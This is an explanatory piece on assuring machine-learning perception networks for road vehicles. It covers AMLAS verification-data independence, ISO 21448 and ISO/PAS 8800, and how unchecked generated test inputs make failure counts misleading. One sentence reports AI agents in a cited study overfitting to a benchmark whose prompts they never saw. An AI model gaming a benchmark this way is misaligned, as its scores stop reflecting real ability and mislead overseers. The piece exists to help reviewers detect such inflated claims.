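AMLAS divides data into three sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. The verification data stays hidden from them until they judge a model fit for release. The AMLAS guidance requires this because developers can add any single failing sample to the training data and find a model that avoids that failure, without making it robust to the wider class of failures. The guidance also requires a log of how the team kept the verification data from the developers. Checks should be more independent for more critical models, up to using separate teams or organisations.

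Failing inputs added to the training data become development data, even if a test team found them. New inputs from the same generator only partly replace them as test data, because they may contain the same traces of the generator and the same labelling mistakes.

This creates a difficulty, because AMLAS also lets developers use what verification reveals to collect more data and improve the model. The verification team can reveal less by reporting only the kind of failure, such as missed signs in fog, and not the images. Developers then collect their own foggy images. But repeated rounds still leak information, which is how Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents overfitted to a benchmark whose prompts they never saw. The final version needs verification data that was not used in earlier rounds.

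Paterson and colleagues say that verification data should be accurate, realistic and deliberately difficult, but need not be balanced between classes. An input can therefore be useful for training but poor evidence of safety, like the impossible traffic records that hardened botnet detectors. The 2021 guidance also lists the coverage methods of DeepXplore and DeepTest as possible verification evidence, but warns that they are not strictly analogous to software coverage. Coverage has proved a poor guide to robustness, so a high coverage score should be treated as weak evidence.

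On data quality, the guidance suggests that an expert review a random sample of altered images, such as medical scans rotated to imitate a patient's position. In Hawkins's example, the team uses generative AI to add rain and glare to photographs, then checks a random sample for relevance and accuracy. Developers who add only the failing inputs to the training data should sample from those failures. In the earlier example, a sample of all 1,000 generated inputs would suggest 10% contamination, while a sample of the failures would suggest 64%.

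### What the vehicle standards cover

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to these questions in cars. The first, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate, such as when a network misreads a sign in fog. ISO says the standard gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and on the activities during operation needed to "achieve and maintain" this kind of safety. It has separate clauses on the recommendation for release and on evaluating and resolving problems found in operation.

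ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends that standard and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to AI. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to define how they gather, create, verify, validate and maintain their datasets, look for weaknesses that could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. Unchecked labels inherited from seeds would be an obvious weakness. Verification must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and confidence that it has no unintended behaviour. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the verification data.

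ISO/PAS 8800 covers changes after release in a clause on "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", and in another on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. AMLAS applies its deployment stage to every update of a component. That stage can matter even if retraining went well. Paterson and colleagues describe a case where a software library on the car's computer stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on that hardware.

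ISO/PAS 8800 is for road vehicles, and AMLAS is mainly for networks trained on labelled examples rather than large language models, so neither covers every model.

### How invalid inputs distort the record

Developers may want to cite a fall in recorded failures as evidence of greater safety. Suppose that the 100 invalid inputs among the same 1,000 are all readable digits with wrong labels. The original network classifies 80 of them correctly, and the generator records these as failures. On the other 20, the network gives the inherited label and is wrong, but the generator records no failure. The network also misclassifies 45 valid inputs, so the generator records 125 failures in total, while the network makes 65 real errors.

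Suppose that retraining on unchecked failures repairs ten of the 45 valid failures and makes the network mislabel 60 of the 80 digits it previously labelled correctly. Suppose also that retraining on checked failures repairs all 45 and changes nothing else. Both networks then receive a new batch with the same composition.

| Network | Recorded failures | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 125 | 65 |
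| Retrained on unchecked failures | 55 | 115 |
| Retrained on checked failures | 80 | 20 |

Recorded failures fall by 56% for the network that got worse and by only 36% for the one that got better. The inflated count before retraining makes learning the wrong labels look like a safety gain, and the 80 disputed digits make a successful repair look incomplete. Negative flip rates have the same problem, because a change from a correct "7" to the inherited label "1" counts as a positive flip.

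Changing how failures are counted can also create a false improvement. In the earlier example, a validator that was right 77% of the time reduced the count from 125 failures to about 53. If developers introduced it after retraining, the count would fall by more than half even if the network had not changed.

### What to report and what to claim

A reader of a safety argument needs enough information to rule out these explanations for an apparent gain.

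| Information to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of the seeds, and which seeds contributed to training and to testing | Altered copies of one seed in both sets can inflate the result |
| Generator, settings and rule for counting a failure | A robustness figure applies to the inputs that produced it |
| Numbers of inputs generated, failing and added | Keeping only failures raises contamination |
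| Measured shares of unrecognisable, out-of-domain and wrong-label inputs, with the sample size and number of judges | These faults affect training differently |
| Any validator used, and its error rates on valid and invalid inputs | Filtering can change the count without changing the model |
| Training procedure, number of runs, and results for a control without the failures | Extra training or chance may explain the gain |
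| Accuracy on clean data, on an unused generator, and on difficult natural data with labels that people have checked | The gain may be limited to one generator |
| Positive and negative flips in each class, with a review of new errors that affect safety | Averages can hide dangerous regressions |
| Who had access to the verification data, and how many versions the team tested on it | Repeated use weakens its independence |
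| Which earlier tests the team repeated, and on what hardware | Old results do not describe the new weights |

The figures need margins of error. If people check a random 100 of the added inputs and find 20 invalid, the 95% confidence interval for contamination runs from about 13% to 29%. Margins of error are especially important for rare classes. A network that recognises 194 of 200 new stop signs scores 97%, but the interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so the test does not establish that the network meets a 95% requirement.

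By testing the finished network on enough independent images, the developer could claim that this version recognises at least 95% of stop signs in stated conditions, including fog up to a measured density. The claim would be equally strong if the developer had improved the network some other way. A fall in failures on one generator's inputs shows only that the network's outputs now match that generator's labels more often. Unless people have checked those labels, this is not evidence that the network is safer.
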